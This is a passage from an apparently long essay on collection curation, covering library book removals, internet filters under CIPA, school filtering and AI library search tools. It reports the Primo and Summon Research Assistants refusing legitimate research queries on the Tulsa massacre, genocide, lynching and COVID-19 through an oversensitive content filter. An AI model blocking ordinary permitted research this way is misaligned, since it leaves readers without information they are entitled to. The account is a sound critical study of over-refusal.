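Duncan counted five justices who rejected a right to receive particular books from a school library. Higginson counted seven who accepted that officials may not choose a school library's books in a narrowly partisan way. Both counts are right, because four justices held both positions. One was Harry Blackmun, who thought a state had no duty to provide ideas but couldn't remove books just because officials disapproved of the ideas in them. The Llano readers were asking for something close to Blackmun's position, which was never the opinion of a majority.

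Duncan's best argument is that a library also keeps a book from its readers by never buying it, so a right to contest removals would soon become a right to contest purchases. Asheim had made the same point about a reader who can't find *Ulysses*. Blackmun's answer in *Pico* was that a removal is stronger evidence of an improper motive, because a library has many innocent reasons for not buying a book, starting with money, but few for discarding one it has already chosen and has room for. The Llano County removals also produced emails, lists and witnesses, which a decision not to buy rarely does. A court could reasonably treat the two differently even if the reader's loss is the same.

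### Later rulings on school libraries

Other appeals courts have since taken up the question for school libraries, where officials have more say because schools exist to teach children. On April 6, 2026, a unanimous Eighth Circuit panel held that the government probably has broad but not unlimited authority over which books public school libraries remove, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The panel treated the choice of books as school-sponsored speech, which a legislature can regulate for educational reasons. This reasoning is narrower than Duncan's and doesn't obviously extend to a public library, which has no curriculum. Publishers Weekly (2026) reported that the publishers and students who had sued asked the full court to rehear the case.

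In March 2025, a judge in Colorado ordered a school district to reshelve the books it had removed. The district appealed, but Publishers Weekly's *Defendants in Crookshanks v. Elizabeth School District Abandon Appeal* reports that it later gave up. The Tenth Circuit therefore never ruled on the question.

Two Florida judges reached different results in 2025, and the Eleventh Circuit heard arguments in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Book Removal Is ‘Government Speech,’ Florida Tells 11th Circuit* (2026) reports that the state defended its view that removing books is government speech, even for a school library with books only by Republicans or only by men.

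### Who can get the book elsewhere

Duncan told critics who spoke of book bans to take a deep breath, because a disappointed reader can buy the book or borrow it from a friend. It is true that the county hadn't made any of the 17 books illegal to own or sell. The evidence in Pitman's court gives some idea of what looking elsewhere involved:

| Where else a reader could look | What it took |
| --- | --- |
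| A bookshop or website | The price of the book |
| Another library, by interlibrary loan | Postage and a wait of weeks |
| The county's e-book service | A suitable device, and luck, since most of the 17 weren't on it |
| Copies behind the library's own counter | Knowing to ask, since they weren't on the shelves or in the catalogue |

After the readers sued, an anonymous donor gave the library the copies behind the counter. The donor turned out to be Mitchell, the county's lawyer, who then argued that the readers had lost nothing because they could borrow these copies. That was true of the seven people who sued, but other readers had no way of knowing the books were there.

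The argument works well for an adult with some money who already knows which book they want. It is much weaker for a child, for a family that depends on the library because it can't afford books, or for a teenager who doesn't want to ask at the counter for *Being Jazz*, a transgender girl's memoir. It fails for people who would have found the book by browsing.

Justice William Rehnquist had made the same argument in *Pico*, but about a school library. The nine books in that case were easy to find elsewhere, and the local public library had put all of them on display. In Llano County, the public library itself removed the books. The argument also gets weaker as more libraries rely on it. Pitman objected that the argument would let officials excuse any removal, whatever their motive, as long as some other library would lend the book.

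Availability elsewhere is one of the standard criteria librarians themselves use when discarding books. It is sensible when a librarian has checked that another branch has a copy, but it doesn't justify removing a book because of its ideas.

### What a corpus would need

The Llano ruling concerns government-run libraries. The First Amendment doesn't restrict private AI companies, which can drop a document from a corpus for any reason. Duncan's opinion relies on cases that protect a private newspaper's freedom to choose what it prints. A ministry's chatbot would be closer to the county library, though the Llano judges didn't consider one. Private and government operators could still copy the library procedure voluntarily.

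Users would need a public list of the documents in the corpus and a public log of the operator's deletions, with the reasons. Letting users search the documents directly would also help, since the retriever can fail to return a document that is on the list. If the removed material is dangerous, an attacker could use a list of titles to learn what to look for, so the operator might publish only the number of documents removed and the reasons, and show the titles to an outside reviewer.

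Users would also need a way to ask for a document to be added, restored or removed. Library challenge forms are mostly for requesting removals, but the people who lose most from a narrow corpus need documents added. At least two reviewers, one of whom had no part in the original choice, would read the whole document, apply the written selection policy and reply with their reasons. The losing side could appeal. A handful of residents started the removals in Llano County, so reviewers should weigh the reasons people give, not the number of complaints.

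A hospital should immediately remove a leaflet with the wrong dose from its chatbot's corpus, even though a library can leave a challenged book on the shelf for weeks. An operator that normally keeps challenged documents in place during review would therefore need an exception for errors that could injure someone, with a deadline after which the document goes back unless the reviewers have confirmed the removal. The county described the order to "pull" books in Llano as temporary, but the order set no date for putting them back.

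## Internet filters in libraries and schools

A web filter blocks pages that its maker has put in a forbidden category. In 2000, about 7% of American public libraries had filters on all their internet terminals. That December, Congress passed the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which made filtering a condition of receiving federal technology grants and federal discounts on internet access, known as the E-rate.

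According to the Federal Communications Commission's guide *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA)*, a library or school must block obscene pictures and child pornography on all its computers, and pictures harmful to minors on any computer that minors use. It must also hold a public hearing or meeting before adopting its policy. Staff may turn the filter off for an adult who wants access for "bona fide research or other lawful purposes". The law covers only pictures, but the filters libraries bought to comply with it also block text.

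### How a filter sorts the web

A group of libraries, readers and website publishers sued to stop the law from applying to public libraries. After the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania described four leading filters in detail in its *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) Ruling* (2002). When someone requests a page, the filter looks up the address in a list. Three of the filter companies had lists of 200,000 to 600,000 addresses, sorted into 30 to 40 categories, and the library chose which categories to block. The categories in one filter, Bess, included "Pornography", but also "Jokes", "Swimsuits" and "Tasteless/Gross".

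The companies found pages by typing keywords into search engines and following links. Software sorted many of the pages by their wording, and people reviewed some or all of them. Each company had between eight and a few dozen reviewers, while the web was growing by about 1.5 million pages a day, so the companies often labelled a whole site after looking only at its home page. Bess classed everything in the online magazine Salon as "Sex, Profanity" because Salon ran a regular column about sex. Most companies also didn't routinely recheck sites they had labelled. The software could read only text, which was a serious defect under a law about pictures. Software can now recognise images well, but people still have to decide what a category such as "Tasteless" should cover.

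Libraries couldn't simply choose to block what the law required, because none of the filter vendors' categories matched the legal definitions. A librarian could block or unblock single addresses on the library's own network, but couldn't read the vendor's list, which was a trade secret. Librarians could find mistakes only by testing addresses one by one or waiting for readers to run into them. A filter inside an AI search tool for a library can be kept secret in the same way.

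The judges illustrated the trade-off between overblocking and underblocking with two extreme filters, and any useful filter falls between them. A filter that blocked only one pornographic site would never overblock, while one that allowed only the *Sesame Street* website would never underblock.

### What the stricter settings achieved

The best measurement of this trade-off is *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, a 2002 study backed by the Kaiser Family Foundation (a health research charity now called KFF) and published in the medical journal *JAMA*. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues imitated teenagers searching the web, running 24 searches on health topics and 6 for pornography. They sorted the 3,987 results by content into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornography sites and 1,004 others, and also compiled a list of 586 leading health sites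 for teenagers. They then tested seven filters, six common in schools and libraries and one sold for home use, at two or three levels of strictness each.

At the least restrictive setting, which blocked only pornography, the filters stopped an average of 87% of the pornography sites and 1.4% of the health sites. The products differed little, ranging from 84% to 90% for pornography and from 0.6% to 2.3% for health. The averages rose to 90% and 5% at moderate settings, and to 91% and 24% at the strictest.

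The cost of each step is easier to see with equal numbers of sites. For every 1,000 pornography sites and 1,000 health sites, the averages give:

| Setting | Pornography sites blocked | Extra pornography blocked | Health sites blocked | Extra health sites blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least restrictive | 870 | | 14 | |
| Moderate | 900 | 30 | 50 | 36 |
| Most restrictive | 910 | 10 | 240 | 190 |

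Given equal numbers of health and pornography sites, moving to the moderate setting would block 1.2 more health sites for each additional pornography site, and moving from there to the strictest setting would block 19. The published percentages are rounded, so the last step's one-point gain in pornography blocked could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points. Even at two points, that step would block about nine more health sites for each additional pornography site. The study's own sample had nearly five health sites for every pornography site, so the last step blocked about 470 more health sites and about five more pornography sites.

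Some schools may have chosen a strict setting to block more than pornography, since the stricter levels added subjects such as nudity and violence. The table doesn't count this as a benefit. But CIPA didn't require schools to block those additional subjects, and the strict settings blocked just as much health information whatever a school's reason for using them.

The filters blocked a far larger share of results than average for searches on sexuality. Even at the mildest setting, they blocked about 10% of the health sites returned for some of these searches, such as "condoms" and "gay". At the intermediate setting, they blocked 20% to 27% of the results for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay", according to PBS (2002). At the strictest setting, they blocked 50% to 60% of the results for such terms and 10% of the results on diabetes, according to HealthDay. The Associated Press (2002) reported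 that the blocked pages included a government page on herpes and a Food and Drug Administration guide to birth control.

At the least restrictive setting, the loss was small for most health questions, since a search returns many results and a reader can open the next one. Richardson told HealthDay that poor spelling and badly organised web pages were bigger obstacles. KFF's *See No Evil* (2002), the foundation's summary, concluded that filters could block pornography without seriously impeding health research if libraries avoided the strictest settings. But KFF Health News' *Internet Filters Often Block Sex Education Sites, Study Says* reported that just one of 20 school districts and library systems polled used the least restrictive setting. The poll was small, but it suggests that the 1.4% figure applied to few real terminals. The setting mattered more than the brand, so whoever configured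 the filter had more influence over what readers lost than whoever chose the vendor.

### The Supreme Court's decision

The district court struck down the library provisions in May 2002. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *United States v. American Library Association* on June 23, 2003, though no opinion had a majority. Much of the disagreement among the five opinions is about how easily an adult can get a page unblocked.

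Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, treated filtering as a way of choosing a collection. Libraries already kept pornography off their shelves, and he saw no reason to judge them differently for blocking it online. He acknowledged that filters block innocent pages, but thought this hardly mattered because an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a page or turn the filter off. The government's lawyer had assured the Court that the adult wouldn't have to give a reason. Some readers might be too embarrassed to ask, but Rehnquist replied that the Constitution doesn't guarantee access to information "without any risk of embarrassment".

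The other two justices who voted to uphold the law relied more heavily on unblocking. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that there was little to the case if librarians would unblock pages "without significant delay". If a library couldn't or wouldn't do so, he added, its adult users could bring their own lawsuit. Justice Stephen Breyer compared the burden of asking with that of familiar library practices, such as requesting a book from closed stacks or from another library, which also require readers to give their names and wait.

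Justice John Paul Stevens replied that readers can't judge whether a page is worth asking for until they have seen it. He compared the law to keeping a large part of a library in unmarked, locked rooms. He objected to Congress imposing filters nationwide, but not to a local library trying them out for children.

Justice David Souter, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, said he wouldn't have dissented if adults could get an unfiltered terminal simply by asking, but he didn't believe the law gave them that. Under the law, a library "may" unblock but doesn't have to, and the reference to research and lawful purposes implies that staff can ask what the purpose is. The FCC had also declined to set a national rule on when to unblock. So eight of the nine justices would have accepted a filter that any adult could switch off at once, but they disagreed about whether this was one. *United States v. American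 Library Association* (2003), a Cato Institute commentary on the case, notes that a majority seemed to think the law may require libraries to disable filters for adults who ask.

Souter also rejected the comparison with buying books. A library turns down books because it lacks money and space, but opening a web page costs it no more than blocking one. He thought filtering was closer to buying an encyclopedia and cutting out pages. Like Blackmun in *Pico*, he found it more suspicious for a library to withhold something it already has than not to acquire it.

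Librarians had been having a similar argument in Asheim's terms. One of them, Pinnell-Stephens, a collection manager at a public library in Alaska, called filters censorship. She contrasted them with approval plans, in which a vendor proposes books and the library decides whether to accept each one. She was too pessimistic in suggesting that libraries might be unable to allow individual sites, since the district court found that all four products let them do so. Her better point is that a library installs a filter knowing that it will block lawful pages.

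Rehnquist pointed out that a library offering only websites its staff had reviewed would exclude far more than a filter does. A filter that blocks only pornography serves Asheim's aim of giving readers more points of view far better than any hand-picked list could. An operator who confines an AI system to 500 approved documents may have a kinder motive than one who filters the open web, but the user will probably find less.

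### What happened when readers had to ask

The district court's evidence on unblocking gives the dissenters some support. At the libraries the government had put forward, deciding whether to unblock a page sometimes took between 24 hours and a week. None gave the reader unrestricted access in the meantime, and staff usually based the decision on whether the page was suitable for minors, even when an adult was asking. The introduction to the district court's ruling mentions delays. Kennedy dismissed that remark as not a specific finding, but the court's findings of fact include the delays at these libraries.

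Few people asked libraries to unblock sites. The library in Fulton County received about six requests a year. Westerville, Ohio, had fewer than ten in over two years, and Greenville, South Carolina, had 28 in roughly a year and a half, although its filter logged more than 500,000 records a day. The judges had found substantial overblocking at these libraries, so they concluded that readers were reluctant to ask.

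The counts alone don't prove this, though it is plausible. Readers may have opened another page instead, or not known that they could ask. The testimony is more direct evidence. Emmalyn Rood had used a library computer at 13 to read about her sexual identity, and said she wouldn't have asked a librarian to turn off a filter for that. Mark Brown, who researched breast reconstruction for his mother after her surgery, said he would have been too embarrassed to ask. One of the websites in the lawsuit, AfraidtoAsk.com, was meant to give medical information to people who didn't want to ask anyone for it, and several leading filters blocked it.

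Some searches suffer most from the delay in unblocking a page, and others from the embarrassment of asking. A student with an essay due tomorrow can't use a page that is unblocked next week, even if asking is easy. Someone worried about a sexually transmitted disease might be willing to wait a week but not to give a name. Breyer's comparison with interlibrary loan works best for a reader who knows exactly which item they want and doesn't mind other people knowing.

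The library in Tacoma, Washington, let people send a request from the terminal without identifying themselves. Its head librarian also checked the logs for pages the filter had blocked by mistake and unblocked them without waiting for a complaint. For embarrassing subjects, checking the logs is a better remedy than a request form, but it reduces privacy. The library kept records that could have linked requests to individuals, and the librarian twice gave logs to the police after finding apparent attempts to open child pornography.

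### School filters now

Pupils depend more on a filter's settings than adults do, because under the E-rate rules staff can't switch the filter off for a minor. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, asked 26 school districts for their filtering records for *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024). Sixteen districts in 11 states supplied them, and their filters had logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in a month. That figure includes advertisements and images within pages, many of which a pupil wouldn't notice.

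Thirteen of the districts reported which categories triggered the blocks. Games and social media were the most common, and pornography wasn't in the top ten in any of them. This shows that schools use the filters mostly for purposes other than blocking pornography. Officials in two districts described a policy of blocking any category without a clear educational use. Pornography's low ranking doesn't show that the filters were bad at stopping it, since pupils may seldom look for it on a school computer.

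Some filter categories favour one side of a dispute. The Rockwood district in Missouri blocked younger pupils from the website of the Trevor Project, which offers suicide prevention to LGBTQ young people, but not from the websites of groups opposed to gay rights. The filter's vendor had created a category called "human sexuality" for LGBTQ support and information, with no matching category for groups opposed to gay rights, so the district did not need to compare the two sets of websites to end up blocking only one. A court had ruled against another Missouri district over the same pattern more than a decade earlier.

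Surveys suggest that filters often interfere with schoolwork. *Out of Step* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, reports on online surveys from the summer of 2024, including one of 1,316 pupils aged roughly 14 to 18. About 70% of teachers and pupils said filters got in the way of assignments, according to The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is ‘More Pervasive’ Than Expected, New Data Shows* (2025). In the previous year's survey, 57% of teachers did. One Spanish class lost its lesson on newscasts because the filter blocked every link to the broadcaster Telemundo. Another class couldn't read Emily Dickinson's letters because the district had blocked the Internet Archive, according to The Markup's *Online Censorship in Schools Leaves Teachers in the Lurch Too* (2024).

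These are people's impressions, not error rates, and a pupil who hit one blocked page all year might answer the same way as one who hit them daily. Complaints also come from people who want stronger protection. *Parents' Survey* (Tutor, 2025), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, found that filters often miss obscene material and can also block too much about medical treatment, drugs and relationships.

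Three-quarters of the teachers in the 2024 survey said pupils used workarounds to reach the unfiltered internet. If they are right, filters protect fewer pupils than the block counts suggest, and the losses fall mainly on pupils without a phone or computer at home. In the earlier survey, 62% of teachers in high-poverty schools said filtering could make assignments harder, compared with 50% in schools with less poverty.

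Three of the 16 districts let pupils appeal a block themselves, three took requests through teachers, and ten had no way for pupils to appeal. In Katy, Texas, a pupil named Cameron Samuels first found the "human sexuality" category blocked in ninth grade and challenged the block as a senior. Administrators refused to lift it, but the school board overruled them and opened the category to high school pupils. The board later refused a mother's request to unblock the Trevor Project in elementary schools.

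## Library search assistants that would not answer

Many university libraries rent their search page from Ex Libris, a software company owned by Clarivate. Its two main search products, Primo and Summon, include an optional AI feature called Research Assistant, which uses academic publications to answer questions. In 2025, librarians found that it refused to answer some questions about massacres, lynching and COVID-19, although academics have written about all three at length.

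### How the assistants work

Ex Libris launched Primo Research Assistant in September 2024 and Summon Research Assistant in March 2025. Kuchar and Bloch-Winkler (2025) reported in *Empower your Research and Discovery with Primo and Summon Research Assistant* that more than 600 institutions were running one and that users made over 90,000 searches a week, which is only about 150 per institution.

Both versions are RAG systems. Their corpus is most of the Central Discovery Index, Ex Libris's huge database of records for articles, books and other publications. Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant* describes five steps:

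1. A language model rewrites the question as several alternative keyword searches joined by OR.
2. The index returns the records that match.
3. The system re-ranks up to 30 of the top results and picks the five that best fit the question.
4. The model writes a short overview from the abstracts of those five, with references.
5. The user sees the overview and the five sources.

One of Ex Libris's sample questions is whether Picasso's time in Paris influenced his artistic style. The model might turn that into search terms such as "Picasso Paris influence" OR "Picasso artistic development France". It never reads the full articles, so a finding that isn't in an abstract can't appear in the overview.

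The model has to write the search first, so if a filter stops the question from reaching the model, no search runs and the user doesn't even get a plain list of sources.

### Fifteen searches that failed

Within a week of Summon's launch, librarians on an email list reported that searches for "Tulsa race riot" and "Tulsa race massacre" produced an error message and no results. Both phrases refer to a white mob's destruction of a prosperous black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, in 1921. In *We Couldn’t Generate an Answer for your Question*, Jay Singley, who runs the circulation desk at a state-run high school in North Carolina, describes trying other controversial terms in March and April 2025. Singley used a test version of Summon that pupils couldn't see, and found 13 more terms that produced errors.

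| Subject | Searches that failed | Of these, too short under Ex Libris's current rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tulsa in 1921 | Tulsa race riot; Tulsa race massacre | None |
| Genocide | Genocide in Palestine; Rwandan genocide; Armenian genocide; genocides across the world; history of genocides | None |
| Lynching | lynching; lynching in the united states; lynchings in the united states | lynching |
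| COVID-19 | covid; covid data; COVID-19 | covid; COVID-19 |
| Other | Gaza war; january 6 | Both |

The last column suggests that some of the searches failed because they were too short. Primo's assistant now requires at least two words and ten characters, and Ex Libris says shorter queries get the message "We couldn't generate an answer for your question." Singley got the same message. An older edition of Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant*, from about mid-2025, doesn't mention a minimum length, so the rule may not have existed when the tests were run. If it did, five of the 15 failures may have had nothing to do with the subject of the search. The other ten need a different explanation, which Ex Libris gave for the two Tulsa searches.

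Comparison searches would have settled much of this. "Cold War" is as long as "Gaza war", and "Boston massacre" contains the same alarming word as "Tulsa race massacre". Singley doesn't report trying searches like these, or how many controversial terms worked normally. The list therefore shows that particular searches failed, but not how often searches fail or whether they fail more often on some subjects than others. It also comes from one person's test of one library's system, and the assistant can respond differently to the same question.

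They also looked up the directors of *No Other Land*, an Oscar-winning documentary by Palestinian and Israeli filmmakers. Most of the names produced the error, and one produced partial and inaccurate results. Singley wondered whether the cause was a biased filter or a shortage of academic writing about the film, and called for more research. The shortage could at least explain the poor answer, since the assistant leaves out news, where most writing about a new film appears.

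### Whose filter it was

In its first reply, Ex Libris blamed "safeguard policies enforced by our AI service provider" and said that neither Primo nor Summon controlled them. It advised users to try other wording, such as "tulsa black wall street", which would bring up material on the same events.

If that advice was right, the filter protected nobody, because the documents were still in the index and anyone could get them with a different phrase. But readers had to know already that people called the destroyed district Black Wall Street, which is the kind of fact people use a library search to learn.

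Librarians asked who the provider was, what its policies were, which terms it blocked and whether a library could change the settings. According to Singley, Ex Libris had not fully answered by July. In *When AI Shadowbans Research*, McKissock (2025) identifies the cause as the content filter in Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft cloud service that supplied the language model.

Aaron Tay, a librarian who tests AI search tools, at first assumed that the model itself was refusing. *Guardrails don't fit with scholarship*, Temilib's repost of another librarian's blog, quotes Tay's explanation of why a cloud company's filter would be stricter than the model. The filter is meant to protect cautious corporate customers from embarrassment, whereas a model's developer loses users if the model refuses too much. This is plausible, though Tay offered it only as a likely reason. In *Aaron Tay's Musings about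 librarianship*, Tay also disclosed serving on Clarivate's advisory council for academic AI.

Clarivate gave its own account on September 17, 2025, in *Guardrails for Responsible AI*. The company explained that the model's developer and the cloud provider may each run a content filter, and acknowledged that these filters can block legitimate research on war crimes and atrocities. It had adjusted its settings so that searches on genocide and civil rights history now worked, while requests for instructions on building weapons were still blocked.

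So Clarivate could change the settings. *Content filtering*, documentation from the cloud provider, Microsoft, covers severity levels and how far they can be configured. The first reply may have been narrowly true, because the filter belongs to a platform that Clarivate's products share rather than to Primo or Summon. But a librarian who read it would have concluded that only the provider could fix the problem. The librarian whose post Temilib republished found no such blocking in two other AI-enhanced library products, ProQuest One Business and EBSCO's Academic Search Complete. Even Microsoft's own Copilot Chat discussed the topics.

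Clarivate also said that the original settings, from May 2024, had suited the tools' initial needs and proved oversensitive only as more people used the tools. This is hard to accept, because a search for the Tulsa massacre was just as legitimate in 2024, and the growth in users explains only why somebody noticed the problem.

Clarivate hasn't published how many searches the filter stopped, before or after the change, or how many of them were harmful. The filter probably added little safety, because the assistant answers from academic abstracts, and Clarivate credits this design with greatly reducing the risk of problematic answers. Very few people go to a university library's search page for help with a crime, so most of the searches the filter stopped were probably legitimate.

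The mistakes also affected some subjects more than others. A filter for violent language will tend to flag the history of people who suffered violence, even if its designers didn't intend that. This would explain the genocide and lynching searches. It would not explain the failure of "covid data", which is just long enough to pass the current length rule, and nobody has publicly explained that failure.

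### Whether the blocking has stopped

The best evidence is a small retest on September 24, 2025, reported in Winona State University's library guide *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Research*. "Genocide in Palestine" now produced a summary. "Gaza War" still gave an error, but "War in Gaza" worked. "COVID-19" failed, but "How many people have died of COVID 19?" got an answer. Both failed queries have fewer than ten characters, so they probably failed because of their length rather than their subject.

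No library appears to have published a similar test in 2026. In January 2026, the University of Aberdeen's *AI-Powered Searching with Primo Research Assistant* still warned students that filters remove topics "considered by the company to be controversial or sensitive". It named no topic that currently fails, so the warning may be left over from 2025. The blocks that librarians reported have probably gone. However, Ex Libris has since replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 Mini, and a new model or new settings could block different searches without any announcement. Tay is still unsure how serious the problem is in *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me*, a 2026 retrospective.

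The error message hasn't improved much. Someone who searches for "covid" today gets the same sentence that people once got when they searched for the Tulsa massacre, and can't tell whether the query was too short or its subject was blocked. "Please use at least two words" would be more helpful for short queries. When a filter is responsible, the message could include that reason and a link to the ordinary library search.

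### What the assistant can't search

A search that works still covers less than most users would expect. The current Primo documentation, in a version from June 2026, lists several exclusions:

- all content from Elsevier (which publishes *The Lancet*), JSTOR (an archive of academic journals), the magazine publisher Condé Nast and DataCite (which registers research datasets), even when it comes through another supplier
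- newspapers, newsletters and other news
- many subscription databases that index and summarise articles
- records without a good enough abstract or description
- withdrawn and retracted documents, along with the notices of their retraction

A 2025 version of Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Summon Research Assistant* also lists the American Psychological Association (APA) as excluded, as did the older Primo guide. APA was no longer on the list of exclusions that Pruka (2025), a librarian at Winona State, posted on September 24, 2025, and it isn't on the current Primo list. But Aberdeen's guide still included it in January 2026, so a student who relies on a library's own page may get an outdated list.

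Excluding retracted papers is sensible curation. The publishers' content is missing for a different reason. Ex Libris notes that some content providers are still discussing generative AI tools with their stakeholders, and Tay points out that publishers have a strong commercial incentive to withhold their abstracts and full text from AI search companies. A library can therefore pay for Elsevier's journals and offer its students an assistant that does not search them.

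CARLI's *Primo VE Research Assistant*, a set of notes from an Illinois library consortium, reports that the assistant at the time searched beyond the library's own holdings and that the library couldn't change this. As a result, it could recommend articles that students couldn't open and leave out others that they could. It also missed most material from EBSCO, a large supplier that doesn't contribute to the index. Ex Libris later added an option to show only what is available online.

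The gaps affect some subjects more than others. A student who asks about the Tulsa massacre now gets an overview, but it is based on five abstracts from a collection without newspapers or JSTOR, and a historian would want both. History articles often have no abstract, which is another reason they are missing. These gaps can arise without anyone disliking the subject. Nobody seems to have measured how much they change the answers, although Ex Libris could do so by running the same questions with and without the excluded publishers.

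A user can get around most of this by clicking "View more results", which runs the assistant's keyword search on the ordinary Primo page, where JSTOR and Elsevier content reappears. CARLI thought the link could also teach beginners how to build a search, but it doesn't help students who read only the overview.

### A refusal or a gap

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard censorship, such as refusals and error messages, from soft censorship, in which a model leaves out or plays down important points. Readers experience much the same difference between the two limits on Research Assistant, though "censorship" is too strong a word for a publisher's licensing terms. The blocked searches gave an error, while nothing in an answer shows that some publishers are missing.

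Readers can misunderstand an error message. Singley predicted, "with near certainty", that a student at their school who got one when searching for "Tulsa race massacre" would change topic and probably not tell anyone. They wrote that such a student would take the message to mean the topic wasn't worth pursuing. Singley works with these students, but this is still a prediction, and nobody has published a study of what students did. It is consistent with what happened with older web filters, when very few readers asked a library to unblock a page.

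Clarivate's account implies that its tools had the oversensitive settings from 2024. If so, the Primo assistant may have been refusing such searches for six months before Summon users reported the problem. Those users were librarians, who knew that the material existed.

Still, people who get an error can report it. McKissock considered the problem solved by September 8, 2025, about six months after the first complaints. The exclusion of JSTOR and Elsevier has lasted much longer. An overview with five references looks complete, and CARLI found that the limits weren't clear to users. The notes also describe a default label, "the 5 most relevant sources", as potentially misleading. Libraries can edit that label and could easily improve it by adding a few words about what the assistant doesn't search.

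A refusal is worse for the individual reader than an excluded publisher, because the reader gets nothing and may conclude that their subject is improper. Across all readers, the exclusions probably do more harm, because the filter stopped searches on some subjects for a limited time, whereas the missing publishers can affect any of the 90,000 searches a week.

### Five organisations and one answer

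Nobody decided that students shouldn't read about the Tulsa massacre. The result came from several organisations, each of which controlled a part of the system:

| Organisation | What it controls | What a reader can see of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishers | Whether the assistant may use their abstracts | Nothing, unless they read the documentation |
| Ex Libris and its parent, Clarivate | The index, the ranking, the filter settings and the error message | The error message, but not its cause |
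| Microsoft | The filter's categories and which settings customers can choose | The same error message |
| OpenAI | The model that writes the searches and the overview | The search terms, after clicking "View more results" |
| The library | Whether to offer the assistant, and how to label it | The labels |

The library's name is on the page, and puzzled students would go to the library for help, but it had little say over the answer. It couldn't see or change the filter settings and had no part in the publishers' negotiations. Librarians can't easily apply the selection policy they wrote when they choose neither the documents nor the filter. Ex Libris' launch notice, *Summon Research Assistant is now live* (2025), describes the content as vetted by libraries and the company, but this can't mean that each library had approved what its own readers would get, because at launch the tool searched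 records across the index whether or not the reader's library had the items.

The Scholarly Kitchen (2025), a blog on academic publishing, argues that local librarians had already lost some control of their catalogues to vendors before search assistants arrived, because the vendors' central indexes added millions of records with little local oversight. The assistant adds a model developer and a cloud provider to the chain, which makes it easier for each company to refer complaints to the next.

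A library can still decline the Primo assistant, which is off by default. Most of the 26 participants who answered a survey after CARLI's session on the assistant agreed that it wasn't ready to implement. Libraries have also gained some influence over the corpus. Since November 2026 they have been able to add their local records to it, according to Ex Libris' *Primo VE 2026 Release Notes* (2026), though this too is off by default.

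Ex Libris has been adding natural language search to Primo's main search bar (Kuchar and Bloch-Winkler, 2025). So far, readers have been able to avoid both the filter and the missing publishers by using the ordinary search page. If questions typed there also have to pass through a filtered model, blocked readers will need a plain keyword search.

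## Assistants confined to official sources

A curated corpus should work best on a narrow subject with one accepted authority whose documents are public. Questions about government rules come close to this. The government sets the due date for a tax return, for example, and publishes it on a website. The United States launched a chatbot of this kind in September 2026. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). The British government's GOV.UK Chat is older, and its developers have written much more about how it works and how often it fails.

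### What GOV.UK Chat can search

GOV.UK is the British government's main website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs it, officially launched the chatbot in the GOV.UK phone app on May 14, 2026, according to its announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

The chatbot is a RAG system with a corpus of about 100,000 pages, while the website has over 700,000, according to Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, an official record of the version tested in October 2025. The developers filter out whole types of document, mainly those likely to contain personal data but also some they consider unsuitable for a chatbot, leaving guidance on rules and services.

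Government departments write the guidance, so each one largely determines what GOV.UK Chat can tell people about its own policies. The Government Digital Service chooses which types of document to include. It gives more weight to current and relevant ones, as it explains in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Whenever a department updates a page, the publishing system sends the new version to the corpus.

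A user would struggle to find out which pages GOV.UK Chat leaves out. The Government Digital Service's terms of use, *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), mention only "certain GOV.UK pages". *Which GOV.UK Content is used in Chat Search?* gives a single command that developers can use to print a list of the included document types, so publishing that list would take little work. Developers can also exclude individual pages using a list in a private code repository. *Excluding content from the index* gives the example of a page with personal information, which is a good reason to keep the list private, but outsiders can't check whether every page on it is there for that reason.

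### How it handles a question

A question goes through five steps:

1. A simple check rejects it if it contains a phone number, an email address or a card number.
2. A language model works out what kind of question it is, such as a greeting, a request for advice or something GOV.UK can answer. If the question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask what the user means.
3. The retriever finds passages with a similar meaning and re-ranks them.
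4. A Claude model from Anthropic writes an answer, under an instruction to use the passages and ignore what it learned in training.
5. A further check by a language model looks for advice, an unsuitable tone or poor quality. If the answer passes, the user gets it with links to the pages it came from.

If GOV.UK covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer and points to the nearest guidance. It should decline to answer if GOV.UK doesn't cover the question at all.

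### What the trials found

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, March 2026) reports the latest detailed results, from two public pilots, one on the web with about 10,000 users and one in the app with 641. The earlier survey figures below come from a 2023 pilot, reported in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024).

| Measure | Earlier result | Latest result |
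| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers rated accurate | 76% | 90% |
| In-scope questions answered | Not given | 88% |
| Users who found it useful | Nearly 70% of 157 | 73%, apparently of 45 |
| Users who were satisfied | Just under 65% of 157 | 64%, apparently of 45 |

If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions the chatbot answered, then of every 100 questions within its scope, it answered about 79 accurately and 9 inaccurately, and did not answer 12. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers they marked inaccurate addressed only part of the question. By comparison, the Japanese cancer chatbot answered 71% of the questions its website covered.

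The answer rate excludes questions outside the scope of government guidance. The users who asked them also got no answer, and some wanted an adviser who could look at their personal records.

Accuracy rose by 14 points, but the surveys show no clear gain in usefulness or satisfaction. There were only 45 replies, so the true figure for usefulness could easily be anywhere from 60% to 86%. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, which may partly explain the lack of a clear gain. Users were more satisfied when the researchers simulated faster answers.

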